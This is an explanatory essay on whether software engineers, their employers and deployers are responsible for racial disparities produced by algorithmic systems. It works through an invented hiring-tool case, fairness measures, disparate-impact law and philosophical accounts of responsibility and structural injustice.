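# Are software engineers professionally responsible for the racial harms their systems cause?

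## The question and the terms it needs

Employers use software to decide whom to interview, banks use it to decide whom to lend to, and police use it to decide whom to question. Some of these systems have produced worse outcomes for Black people than for white people. *The Perspective of Software Professionals on Algorithmic Racism* (de Souza Santos, de Lima and Magalhães, 2023) calls this pattern algorithmic racism and lists more expensive car insurance, lower credit scores and denied medical care among its effects. In the Brazilian state of Ceará, a facial recognition system put a photograph of the actor Michael B. Jordan among the suspects for a mass shooting. The paper reports that researchers in health, education and the social sciences want the software industry to take responsibility for such effects. Whether the individuals who write the software are responsible is a separate and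 disputed question.

In an invented case, Maya works for a company that sells hiring software. She builds a tool that scores each job application from 0 to 100. She trains it on the records of past warehouse workers, so that applications resembling those of people who stayed at least a year score higher. The inputs include the distance between the applicant's home and the workplace, but not race. A logistics firm buys the tool and sets it to reject every application that scores below 60, without human review. Six months later, the firm finds that it has rejected Black applicants far more often than white ones.

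Asking who is responsible for a harm can mean asking who caused it, who was at fault, who has to put it right or who must pay. These can be different people.

They can also name different kinds of party. Maya is an engineer, an individual who designs, builds, tests or maintains software, whatever the job title. Her company is the developer, the organisation that builds and supplies the system. The logistics firm is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people. Much writing on the subject blurs the distinction between engineer and developer. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), published on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA), uses "developers" for the teams of programmers and engineers who create a system. Readers who see developers blamed therefore have to check whether the term refers to Maya or her employer.

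The rejected applicants have suffered a racial harm, meaning a loss, exclusion or insult that falls on people because of their race or falls more heavily on one racial group. Such harms include more than lost jobs. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms in them into five categories. Three were already standard in the field. Allocative harms, including the harm done by Maya's tool, concern who gets resources and opportunities. Representational harms concern how a system depicts groups of people. Quality-of-service harms occur when a product works worse for some groups than for others.

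### Four senses of responsibility

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's division of responsibility into causal, role, legal and moral. For Maya's case, the plainest names are causal responsibility, forward-looking responsibility, liability and blame.

Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is at fault. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. Suppose that the distance input, the training records, the cut-off of 60 and the lack of a human reader together sufficed to produce the gap, and that removing any one of them would have prevented it. Then Maya's choice of input and the firm's choice of cut-off were both causes. The test does not rank causes, and Porter and colleagues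 chose it partly to avoid arguments about which one mattered most. Failing to act can also count. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) distinguishes active responsibility, through contributions, from passive responsibility, through omissions. A colleague of Maya's who skipped a planned comparison of scores by race would have passive responsibility.

Blame means being at fault for something one did or failed to do, and it requires more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. Porter and colleagues add that the person must have fallen short of a moral duty, or of the care and respect people can expect from one another. The firm might have raised the cut-off from 40 to 60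 after delivery and told nobody. If the gap appears only at 60, Maya is then a cause of the rejections but can fairly claim she is not to blame.

The knowledge condition shifts over time. The Encyclopedia recounts a case that Friedman discussed in 1990, in which a programmer released a worm, a self-copying program, on the internet and it spread much faster than he had expected. Worms were then so new that Friedman asked whether the programmer had been negligent. Nobody would accept that excuse now. An engineer who says she never imagined that home address could stand in for race is in a similar position, and her excuse gets weaker as more such cases become public.

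Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent or repair a harm, and someone who did nothing wrong can have it. Say Maya leaves and Tom takes over the tool. He caused none of the rejections so far, but once he sees the figures, he plausibly has a duty to report them, and to change the tool if his job allows it. Porter and colleagues propose criteria for assigning such duties fairly: the duty should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. If a developer tells Tom to "make it fair", gives him no data on applicants' race and insists on a release by Friday, it fails to meet the criteria on clarity and support, and probably the one on conflicting duties.

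Liability means being answerable in law, for instance by paying damages, and a party can be liable without having done anything blameworthy. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for civil wrongs that its employees commit. Sources differ on whether liability requires causing the harm. Porter and colleagues make causal responsibility a necessary condition of liability, while *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, allows that someone can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. The difference is probably small, because in the ordinary vicarious case an employee's act caused the harm, even if the employer did nothing itself.

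An engineer can also be to blame without being liable. Suppose Maya notices the gap in an early test and keeps quiet, and the applicants sue only the logistics firm. Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the Encyclopedia summarises, worried about this outcome. On her account, liability is a search for someone who can be blamed and made to compensate the victims, and once someone is found, everyone else is excused. She contrasted it with accountability, under which everyone connected to an outcome has to answer for their part.

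### Measuring a racial disparity

"Far more often" needs numbers. Suppose the firm's records, together with a later check on which applicants could in fact do the job, give these counts:

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 400 | 200 |
| Passed the screen | 200 | 60 |
| Rejected | 200 | 140 |
| Able to do the job | 240 | 120 |
| Able to do the job, but rejected | 60 | 66 |

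The selection rate is the number who passed divided by the number who applied. It is 200/400, or 50%, for white applicants and 60/200, or 30%, for Black applicants. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The tool's ratio of 0.6, or 60%, is well below that threshold.

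The false positive rate is the share of people who should not be flagged whom the system flags anyway. In this case a flag is a rejection, and the people who should not get one are those able to do the job. The tool wrongly rejected 60 of 240 able white applicants, or 25%, and 66 of 120 able Black applicants, or 55%. An able Black applicant was therefore more than twice as likely to lose out. (In other writing on hiring, a "positive" may mean a selected applicant, which turns the measure round.)

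The firm can calculate selection rates from its own files if it records race. To calculate the false positive rate, it must also know which rejected applicants could have done the job, but they never get the chance to show it. Maya, at the developer, may have neither kind of information.

The measures can also give conflicting results. A second hypothetical tool wrongly rejects 20% of able applicants in each group and correctly rejects 80% of the rest. If 300 of the 400 white applicants and 100 of the 200 Black applicants are able to do the job, then 260 white applicants pass (65%) and 100 Black applicants pass (50%). The false positive rates are identical, but the ratio of selection rates is 0.77, still under four-fifths. An engineer told to remove the bias would have to ask which number her employer wants to equalise and who decided what "able" means.

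### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A low ratio shows that a gap exists, but not what kind of discrimination, if any, is behind it. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) describe the two main kinds in *AI Fairness in Practice*, a workbook for the British public sector. Disparate treatment, which British lawyers call direct discrimination, means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, occurs when a rule that does not mention race puts one racial group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Their example of indirect discrimination is a job advertisement for native English speakers, which excludes people of other nationalities however fluent they are.

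If Maya had chosen the distance input to keep Black applicants out, that would be disparate treatment, even though her code never mentions race. She had no such aim here, so the problem is disparate impact, because distance from a suburban warehouse correlates with race in a segregated city. The firm might still try to justify the rule by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, a defense the US guidelines allow, as the National Law Review describes them. Perhaps long commutes make warehouse workers quit. Disparate impact can therefore occur without anyone involved being racist, and proving it does not establish whether Maya is to blame.

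The US federal government is withdrawing its support for the concept. In *Title VII and AI* (2023), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, discussed how existing rules on adverse impact might apply to selection tools that use AI. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact violate the Constitution because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC, and the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) says that private and state-law claims survive it. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines.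 Adverse impact can be calculated the same way whatever happens to the guidelines, but fewer employers may do it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion complicates their decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. A firm that stops testing will have less information about bias to give its supplier's engineers.

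### Where a disparity can enter

Leslie and colleagues trace the points where bias can enter a system, from agenda setting to deployment, and Maya's tool has several. Its goal was to predict who stays a year, which is not the same as who works well. The data came from past workers, and if supervisors treated Black workers badly and they left early, the tool will have learned to score similar applicants down. Using distance as a feature made the scores reflect housing patterns. Testing could have caught the gap if anyone had compared the groups. The decision threshold of 60 turned a difference in scores into a difference in jobs, and using the tool without a human reader removed the last chance to notice. Maya picked the feature, her managers may have picked the goal and the data, and the firm picked the threshold and the setting. When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to hold any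 one of them responsible, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

### What makes an occupation a profession

Professional responsibility is a further category, covering the duties people have as members of a profession, beyond those of any employee or citizen. It therefore exists only where there is a profession to belong to. A profession usually has expert knowledge, a public purpose, shared standards of conduct and the power to discipline members who break them. Surgery has all four. Surgeons have skills that patients cannot easily judge, their work serves health, they answer to common standards, and they can lose the right to operate if they break those standards badly enough.

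Few would dispute that software engineering has the first mark. The second is less clear, since engineers use the same skills to build hospital record systems and slot machines. Professional societies have written codes of ethics, so shared standards exist on paper. Discipline is the weakest point, because in most places people don't need a licence to write hiring software, and an engineer expelled from a professional society can keep the same job.

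People who think software engineering is a profession, or should become one, tend to start from engineers' knowledge and its effects on the public. Donald Gotterbarn, a writer on computing ethics whose views the Encyclopedia sets out, holds that professionalism includes striving to minimise foreseeable harm, whether or not anyone will hold computer experts to account. Sceptics answer that a duty nobody enforces is hard to tell apart from personal conscience, and that an employee who takes orders on goals and deadlines lacks a doctor's independence.

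The dispute matters most when Maya's manager tells her to ship the tool despite a bad test result. If she belongs to a profession, her occupation may give her a duty to refuse, and fellow professionals who would expect her to. If she does not, she still has the duty not to harm others unjustifiably, which Porter and colleagues ascribe to people in general, but she has to work out on her own what it requires of an employee.

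## Arguments that engineers and their industry are responsible

To blame Maya for the rejections, a critic has to show that the rejections, or the pattern in them, wronged somebody, that Maya contributed to the wrong, that she knew or should have known about it, and that she could have acted otherwise without an unreasonable burden on herself. Even if one of these conditions fails, she may still have a forward-looking duty, as Tom did when he took over a tool he had not built.

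Most excuses deny one of the four conditions. *Informatics and Professional Responsibility* (Gotterbarn, 2001) lists excuses that software practitioners give. Some say they were too far removed from the event, or blame the computer, and so deny that they contributed. Others in effect plead ignorance, because they focus so closely on their own task that they never see what lies around it, which the philosopher Michael Davis called microscopic vision. Still others deny the fourth condition by saying that they worked in a team inside a large organisation, or that acting well would have hurt their own interests. Maya might need only an afternoon to compare scores by race before release, but she might lose her job if she refused to ship the tool. Employees' lack of power is a main reason for holding their employers responsible instead.

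### Is an unintended disparity a wrong?

Many people doubt that the first condition holds in a case like Maya's. Nobody set out to exclude Black applicants, and the tool scored everyone by the same formula. They think an employer owes applicants equal treatment, not equal results. A Black applicant who lost points for a long commute has no more cause for complaint than a white applicant from the same street. Racial groups differ in where they live and what they have studied, for reasons much older than the software, so almost any useful rule will select them at different rates. If every such gap were a wrong, hardly any hiring rule would be acceptable. Deliberately closing the gap may also mean scoring individuals differently by race, which these sceptics consider the real wrong.

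Some work on the statistics of fairness supports the sceptics. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, report an argument by the philosopher Brian Hedden that most statistical measures of fairness are not necessary for it. An invented example shows how this could be true. A tool knows each applicant's true chance of staying a year and rejects everyone whose chance is below 50%. Of 200 white applicants, 100 have a 90% chance and 100 have a 10% chance. Of 200 Black applicants, 100 have a 60% chance and 100 have a 40% chance. The tool passes half of each group, and about 100 people in each group would stay. But it rejects about 10 of the 100 white stayers and about 40 of the 100 Black ones. The false positive rates are 10% and 40%, although the tool applies the same cutoff to everyone's true chance. The gap comes entirely from how the chances are spread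 within each group.

But Hedden's conclusion is narrower than the sceptics'. He allows that the unfairness may lie outside the algorithm, whether in society's background conditions, in how people use the predictions, or in side effects such as the spread of stereotypes.

One reply uses the sceptics' own standard, that like cases deserve like treatment. If distance from home has no bearing on how well someone would do the job, Maya's tool treated equally able applicants differently for an irrelevant reason, and more of those it turned away were Black. The hospital algorithm that is the main example in Himmelreich and Lim's *AI and Structural Injustice* did the same thing. It used past medical spending as a measure of illness and so passed over Black patients who were as sick as the white patients it selected. Someone who cares only about equal treatment has reason to object. Lack of intent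 is also no longer an excuse once somebody knows of the error and leaves the system running.

The case is harder when a system's prediction is accurate but reflects past injustice. For example, long commutes may make warehouse workers quit, and Black workers may live further out because landlords kept their parents out of the nearer districts. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young held that there can be a wrong in such cases without a wrongdoer. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, defined structural injustice as a situation in which institutions together put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while widening the opportunities of others. In her example, retold by Himmelreich and Lim, a single mother called Sandy has to leave her flat because a property developer has bought the building. She can afford only a place far from work, spends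 her savings on a car to get there, and then cannot pay the three months' rent that the new landlord wants in advance. She faces homelessness even though everyone she dealt with may have been decent and law-abiding.

A sceptic can call this bad luck. Young answered that all social structures constrain people, but these are unjust because they do so on unfair terms of cooperation. Himmelreich and Lim add that people who exercise power over others must be able to justify it to them, and that nobody could justify to Black citizens a society that persistently disadvantages them. Both replies depend on a theory of justice that covers outcomes nobody chose. Himmelreich and Lim openly assume that Sandy's situation is unjust, and neither reply will persuade a reader who thinks justice concerns only how people treat one another.

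The sceptics are right that a gap in the figures does not prove a wrong, but they have no good defence of a tool that misjudges people. If a tool judges people accurately but reproduces an existing inequality, the first condition holds only if something like Young's view is correct. Her view gives little support for blaming Maya, because no particular person committed the wrong it describes.

### Design choices as value judgements

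Someone who builds a hiring tool must make decisions that no data can settle, such as whether it is worse to reject an able applicant or to interview an unsuitable one. *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers* (Dent, 2018) lists other such decisions: choosing data sets, weighting factors, and trading precision (the share of people the system flags who should be flagged) against recall (the share of people who should be flagged whom the system flags). These design choices are judgements about what matters, and whoever makes such judgements for others, with serious effects on their lives, should answer for those effects.

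Kirsten Martin, who writes on business ethics, argued in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms* (2018) that a firm developing an algorithm also decides how large a part people can play in the resulting decisions. If the design prevents them from taking responsibility, she argued, the designer is accountable for the ethical consequences.

Maya could have built her tool to give the recruiter only a score. She could also have built it to show which inputs lowered the score, let the recruiter change an input to see what happens, and send a random sample of low scorers to interview so that the firm could find out whom it had been missing. Every selection method makes mistakes, and these may be innocent, but an engineer who gives users no way to find or correct them has made a decision that is hard for anyone to reverse after delivery. A company that sells into a field arguably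 takes on that field's rules as well. For example, a company that sells risk scores to courts, where defendants are entitled to contest the case against them, can't fairly insist on keeping its formula secret.

But Maya may have made few of these choices. Other people chose the goal and the cut-off, and someone in sales may have vetoed the random sample because customers would not pay to interview low scorers. Martin's conclusion is about firms, and in such a case it applies far better to the company that developed the system than to the engineer.

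The engineer still bears some responsibility. Carrying out a manager's goal usually involves dozens of smaller decisions that nobody above the engineer ever sees, and Maya's use of distance from home was one of them. Dent concedes that individual researchers in companies often have no chance to speak to the client. He asks them to explain their choices to the people they do deal with, since otherwise those choices may never become known. The developer is therefore answerable for the design as a whole, and to blame if it was careless, while Maya is answerable for the choices that were really hers and for any that she hid.

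### Ignorance as a fault

If Maya never foresaw the effect of the distance input, whether that excuses her depends on why she didn't. A driver who doesn't know his brakes are worn because he has skipped every inspection is still to blame for a crash they cause. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance, meaning that the person is at fault for an earlier failure to find out. Applied to software, the argument is that competent engineers keep up with the well-known dangers of their trade and that racial disparity is now one of them, so an engineer who has never considered it has failed to do part of the job.

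The danger was known by 2018, when Dent was telling fellow researchers to look for characteristics that correlate with legally protected ones. Health organisations have publicly acknowledged it. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* quotes a clinical or professional body that called the disparities in health care a national urgency. An academic organisation cited several studies finding that the SOFA score, which clinicians use to judge how ill a patient is, mispredicts deaths among Black and white patients in a way likely to divert resources away from Black patients. These respondents were health organisations, so their statements are poor evidence of what a programmer at a hiring-software company has read.

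Even an engineer who has read everything on the subject knows only that tools like hers often go wrong, not that hers has. Lin and Chen regard this as a serious obstacle to blaming engineers, because the people who build AI systems often cannot fully explain them either.

But a general warning is a reason to check the particular case. Dent describes a system that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. They were less likely to die because hospitals put them in intensive care, so treating them less urgently would have endangered them. An engineer who can read a model's rules can catch an error like that, but she may not be able to with a more accurate, more opaque model. Dent notes that designers often have to trade accuracy against transparency. So if Maya picked the opaque model for a small gain in accuracy, her ignorance of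 what it was doing was partly her own choice.

On this argument, the engineer could be blamed for failing to compare the groups or ask for the data she needed to do so, even if she did not know the tool was biased. If she asked and the company refused, her ignorance is the company's fault. The argument applies with more force to the developer, which can pay for tests, buy data and hire people who know the research.

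### The duties of experts

Buyers usually know less about a system than the engineers who build it. Dent recounts that two researchers filed 42 open-records requests in 23 American states about predictive software that governments used to support decisions. Only one jurisdiction could supply information about the algorithms and how they were developed. Some of the others cited agreements with their vendors, and many seemed unconcerned. Dent concludes that when buyers can't assess a system, those who can must be honest and forthcoming about it. As in medicine, people who invite others to rely on knowledge those others can't check owe them special care.

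Gotterbarn based his account of that care on the philosopher John Ladd's distinction between negative and positive responsibility. Negative responsibility looks for a culprit and lets everyone else off, which was Nissenbaum's complaint about liability. Positive responsibility is an obligation to consider how one's actions affect other people, and several people can have it at once, in different degrees. In one of Gotterbarn's cases, a programmer wrote code to move an X-ray machine up and down a support pole. The machine moved accurately to every position. After installation, a technician told a patient to get off the table and set the machine to table-top height. The machine crushed and killed the patient, who had not heard. The programmer had solved the problem as someone else had set it, as people solve crossword puzzles. Gotterbarn suggests that if the programmer had pictured the room,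 he might have required an extra confirmation before the machine came down that far. Maya's specification, similarly, called for scores that predict who stays a year and did not require her to compare racial groups.

Gotterbarn holds that professionals, beyond the ordinary duty to make sure their work injures nobody, owe a "higher degree of care" to everyone the product affects. A plumber, who has only the ordinary duty, need not advise a customer on what the new pipes might do to her business. In *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991), Davis instead based professional duty on a profession's code, which he treated as a convention among its members. The convention makes it easier for each of them to resist a manager's pressure because the others will resist it too. An engineer who gives in takes unfair advantage of those who don't. On Davis's view, Maya would owe it to other engineers, as well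 as to the applicants, not to ship a tool she knows to be faulty.

The rejected applicants did not order, pay for or operate Maya's tool. If her duties were only to clients and users, they would not cover these applicants. Most writers on computing ethics think engineers have duties to more people than that. *Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing* (Loui and Miller, 2007), for example, includes the public alongside clients, employers and other professionals.

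Critics think responsibility is now defined too broadly to be useful. *A critique of positive responsibility in computing* (2008) defends programmers against what it calls vague, counterproductive and impossible ideals. It argues that people disagree about what society needs and that nobody has the authority to impose an answer. This objection is especially strong where race is concerned. Maya's employer, her customers and the applicants may disagree about what a fair share of warehouse jobs would be, and her training doesn't qualify her to choose among their views.

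Commentators replied that Gotterbarn had never held the view under attack, as *Response to commentators of "a critique of positive responsibility"* (2009) acknowledges. In fairness to the critic, Gotterbarn did make the strong claim that the disasters at the start of his paper would not have occurred if practitioners had adopted his idea of responsibility. A more modest duty survives the criticism, because Maya needs no theory of social needs to tell a customer that the tool rejects able Black applicants at more than twice the rate of able white ones.

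Of the arguments for engineers' responsibility, this one applies most directly to the individual engineer. It gives her a forward-looking duty of care and makes her blameworthy if she neglects it. Gotterbarn and Davis treat this duty as a professional one, so their versions depend on whether software engineering is a profession. Gotterbarn called computing an emerging profession. Dent's version requires only that those who build a system know more about it than those who rely on it.

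### Shared responsibility for unjust structures

Young was interested in harms for which it makes little sense to single out individuals, and her example was the clothing trade. She reported that one retailer, J.C. Penney, contracted with over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries. Factory owners who broke labour law were to blame, but they could truthfully say that competitors would undercut them if they paid workers more. The retailers and shoppers never met the workers. Looking for culprits, which Young called the liability model, would miss most of what kept the sweatshops going.

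She proposed adding a social connection model, under which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility does not imply guilt, and even the victims share it. Finding one party guilty does not relieve the others of it. The model also opens to question the conditions that people ordinarily accept as normal, whereas liability is assigned for departing from them. It is mainly forward-looking. Each person's responsibility is partial, because nobody can isolate each person's contribution, and people can fulfill it only by acting together.

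Lin and Chen apply the model to AI, with health care as their example. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which is about as severe and mostly affects Black people. Funding and existing data influence which problems developers take up. An engineer who does excellent work on a well-funded disease may widen the gap without wronging anyone. Lin and Chen therefore assign responsibility to company heads, engineers, governments and ordinary people, but what each should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act with others.

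If everyone shares the responsibility, it may seem to have little to do with engineers in particular. In *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, Gunnemyr makes a deeper objection to Young's model, denying that taking part in a structure is what makes people responsible. Suppose a group of people could greatly reduce child prostitution with little sacrifice, although they neither buy sex nor profit from the trade. It seems they ought to act, but Young's model cannot explain why, because they take no part. Conversely, some participants have a good excuse or weightier obligations. Gunnemyr suspects that participation only seems to matter because most participants also meet some other condition: they cause the injustice to continue, are morally responsible for it, benefit from it, have ties to its victims or can do something about it.

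This criticism leaves engineers with more responsibility than before. Maya's work helps keep the pattern going, she draws a salary from it, and she can do something about it that a member of the public cannot. Gunnemyr adds capacity as a ground for holding outsiders responsible, and capacity also separates Maya from the warehouse's customers. Her case fits Young's last condition less well, because she can sometimes remove an input on her own, whereas a single shopper cannot change a factory by refusing to buy a shirt. For other decisions, such as what the tool should predict or whether it should exist, she would need colleagues and managers to join her. The responsibility covers the engineer, the developer and the whole industry, but it is only forward-looking, so blaming Maya for the past requires one of the other arguments.

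### Supposedly neutral design

Scholars of race and technology start from the premise that society already ranks people by race, and that its records and habits of thought reflect this ranking. A system that engineers build from those records using ordinary methods will tend to reproduce the ranking, even if it looks neutral. On this view, engineers contribute to the ranking by doing ordinary work well, and those who want to avoid this have to work against it deliberately.

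Safiya Noble made the case about search engines in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). As Lin and Chen summarise her finding, a global search engine tended to represent women of colour through degrading stereotypes, which is a representational harm. Ruha Benjamin, a scholar of African American studies at Princeton, has broadened the claim to what she calls discriminatory design. In Computer Weekly's interview *Ruha Benjamin, author, Race After Technology*, she warned that technology can hide, speed up and deepen discrimination while appearing neutral or even benevolent compared with the open racism of an earlier time. Some designs openly amplify racial hierarchies, others reproduce social divisions by ignoring them, and some try to correct racial bias but make it worse.

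In medicine, Owens and Walker (2020) turned this conclusion into a demand on artificial intelligence researchers in *Those Designing Healthcare Algorithms Must Become Actively Anti-Racist*. According to a review, *Ethics of AI in Radiology*, they consider race-neutral analysis insufficient and even suggest treating a failure to anticipate structural bias in a dataset as scientific misconduct. This would make ignorance of such bias a professional offence for individual researchers, who, unlike most commercial programmers, work under rules on misconduct.

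Those who hold that employers owe only equal treatment will object that Owens and Walker are wrong to ask engineers to take race into account. The objection rests partly on confusing measuring by race with scoring by race. The radiology review recommends that data represent the patients on whom hospitals will use a system, and that developers analyse its performance separately for each ethnic group. Neither step treats any patient differently because of race, and nor does replacing a bad measure of illness with a better one. The objection does hold against adjusting individual scores until the groups have equal results, and engineers have no special authority to decide on that.

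Lin and Chen, who share Noble's and Benjamin's aims, warn that leaving the problem to engineers and technology companies gives a small group of people unearned power. They cite Noble and Matthew Le Bui, who cautioned against relying too heavily on technical solutions. If racism runs through housing, medicine and policing, an engineer who corrects an algorithm has dealt with one small part of it, and may improve a harmful system's reputation. The usual reply is that engineers should share decisions with others. Sánchez (2021), in *Beyond technical fixes*, asks software engineers to put the people worst affected at the centre of their work, to seek local knowledge of where a system will operate, and to collect only as much data as they can document. She also expects institutions to obstruct engineers who do this. *Governance for anti-racist AI in healthcare* sets out requirements that only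 institutions could impose, including rigorous audits for anti-Black bias and the inclusion of Black researchers and community members in development.

Apart from the charge of misconduct, this argument bears more on developers and the industry than on the individual, and it gives them a forward-looking duty to change how they build. Benjamin also attributed the problem to companies, which she said reward engineers for speed and narrow expertise but not for slowing down to think about the wider effects of their work. She saw more promise in employees who put pressure on their companies together. In June 2018, after a revolt by its workers, Google decided not to renew a contract to develop artificial intelligence for the US military.

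## Arguments that deployers, regulators or employers are responsible instead

Benjamin said that companies reward engineers for speed and not for caution. If so, it may be unfair to expect much of the engineers. There are several arguments that someone other than Maya is responsible for the rejections, such as the logistics firm, her employer or the legislature. Even if one of these arguments is right, Maya may also be responsible, since two parties can both be at fault for the same rejection. Clearing her also requires showing that she did not contribute to a wrong, could not have known of it, or could not reasonably have acted otherwise.

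### The deployer's control

Maya's tool only produced scores. The logistics firm chose to apply it to warehouse jobs in a segregated city, set the cut-off at 60 and chose not to use a human reader. Another customer might have hired everyone and offered free bus passes to recruits with low scores, in which case the same scores would have helped the people who lived furthest away.

Pennsylvania and Virginia let judges consult predictions of reoffending when sentencing, while the US federal courts have a tool to guide efforts to reduce that risk, so a high score can lead to help instead of a stricter penalty. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, warned that a tool can meet a statistical standard of fairness and still produce disparate impact, depending on how and where people use it.

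In Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it*, software engineering researcher David Gray Widder described a satirical example from an academic paper, a system that selects elderly people and turns them into milkshakes. Its designers corrected racial and gender unfairness in the selection, explained how the algorithm worked and let the victims contest errors, but the system was still monstrous because of what it was for.

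On this argument, whoever decides what a system is for and whom it is used on should be responsible for the results. British policy tends towards this view. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes the policy as focusing largely on companies whose products and services incorporate AI. The policy leaves oversight to each sector's regulators, on the view that they are best placed to understand the context.

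But a deployer can control only what it knows about. Brown points out that many deployers need information from further up the supply chain to meet their legal duties, and a way to report faults to the supplier best placed to fix them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a deployer may not know of a risk: a supplier may keep it confidential for commercial reasons, a supplier may not know that it has created one, or the risk may come from the interaction of several firms' components and appear only in use. The paper therefore proposes allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, without reducing what the deployer owes. By those criteria, the logistics firm is most responsible for the cut-off and the missing human reader. It is less clearly responsible for the distance input, which it may not have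 known was there.

Some disparities also persist whatever setting the deployer picks. COMPAS, a tool used by American courts, scores defendants' risk from 1 to 10. When the news organisation ProPublica accused it of bias against Black defendants, critics objected that ProPublica had set the cutoff for high risk too low, at 4, and suggested 7. Chouldechova found large differences in error rates between Black and white defendants at both cutoffs. A court that moved the cutoff would have changed how many people it misjudged without removing the gap.

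Design also affects what deployers do. Widder observes that people could toss guns like frisbees, and a determined person might kill someone with a frisbee, but engineers made guns much more lethal. Maya could have made the software display selection rates by race whenever a customer moved the cut-off, or made fully automatic rejection hard to switch on. Companies sometimes leave such matters vague and then blame the customer. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) calls this scapegoating the human user, and cites Tesla's response to accidents involving its Autopilot driving feature.

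The control argument clears Maya if the firm departed from her company's guidance, for instance by raising the cut-off from 40 to 60 after delivery. It fails if the gap already existed at the setting her company recommended.

### Neutral parts

Someone further from the applicants than Maya has a better excuse. Suppose a programmer called Lena publishes free code that calculates the distance between two addresses. Delivery firms, ambulance services and thousands of others use it, and so does Maya. Lena has never heard of the hiring tool. If she had to foresee every use of her code, she could not publish it, and neither could anyone else who writes general-purpose software. Modern systems contain many such parts. Brown cites an analysis which found that Caffe, a toolkit for building AI systems, relied on more than 130 other software libraries.

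The free software movement made this a principle by holding that people may run a program as they wish, for any purpose. Widder found that open-source contributors use this principle to disclaim accountability for harm. Engineers also express this view in interviews. The view is right in Lena's case, because she neither knew nor should have known about the warehouse, and calculating a distance does not in itself disadvantage anyone.

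Being unable to foresee how a component will be used is a weaker excuse when the component was trained on data from people. Cooper and colleagues note that machine learning toolkits often include models that a large company has already trained, such as the language model BERT. The company designs the model for many purposes, a customer adapts it to one, and bias-related harms can arise from the mismatch between the general design and the specific use. They argue that the maker may be partly to blame if it never said what the model was suitable for. The maker of a model of human faces can foresee that it will be used on Black people's faces, even if it can't foresee every product that will contain the model.

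In June 2020 two prominent researchers argued in public about a component of this kind. A team at Duke University had released PULSE, a program that takes a blurred picture of a face and generates a sharp one that would look the same if blurred. PULSE drew its faces from StyleGAN, a model that researchers at the chip company Nvidia had trained on photographs. When someone gave PULSE a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, it returned the face of a white man.

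Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said the system had been trained mainly on photographs of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and had helped to show that commercial facial recognition was less accurate for darker-skinned women, replied that she was sick of this framing. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) quotes her saying that people can't reduce the harms of machine learning to dataset bias.

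The evidence on PULSE was mixed. The Duke team cited research in which 72.6% of a sample of artificially generated faces were white and 10.1% Black, which fits LeCun's explanation. But the artist Mario Klingemann used the same StyleGAN model with a different search method and got more non-white faces from the same blurred picture of Obama, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020). If he was right, part of the problem lay in code the Duke researchers had written. The researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that even data on the whole American population would give different results depending on how the designer had the system measure its errors.

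Later work on fairness supports Gebru on the general question. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* says that the choice of model, training method and loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) can amplify or lessen inequities. Repairing the data is also harder than it sounds, particularly for Maya, who has no labels for race. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, the researcher Sara Hooker pointed out that engineers would need to know in advance which sensitive attributes lead to harm and have complete, reliable labels for them.

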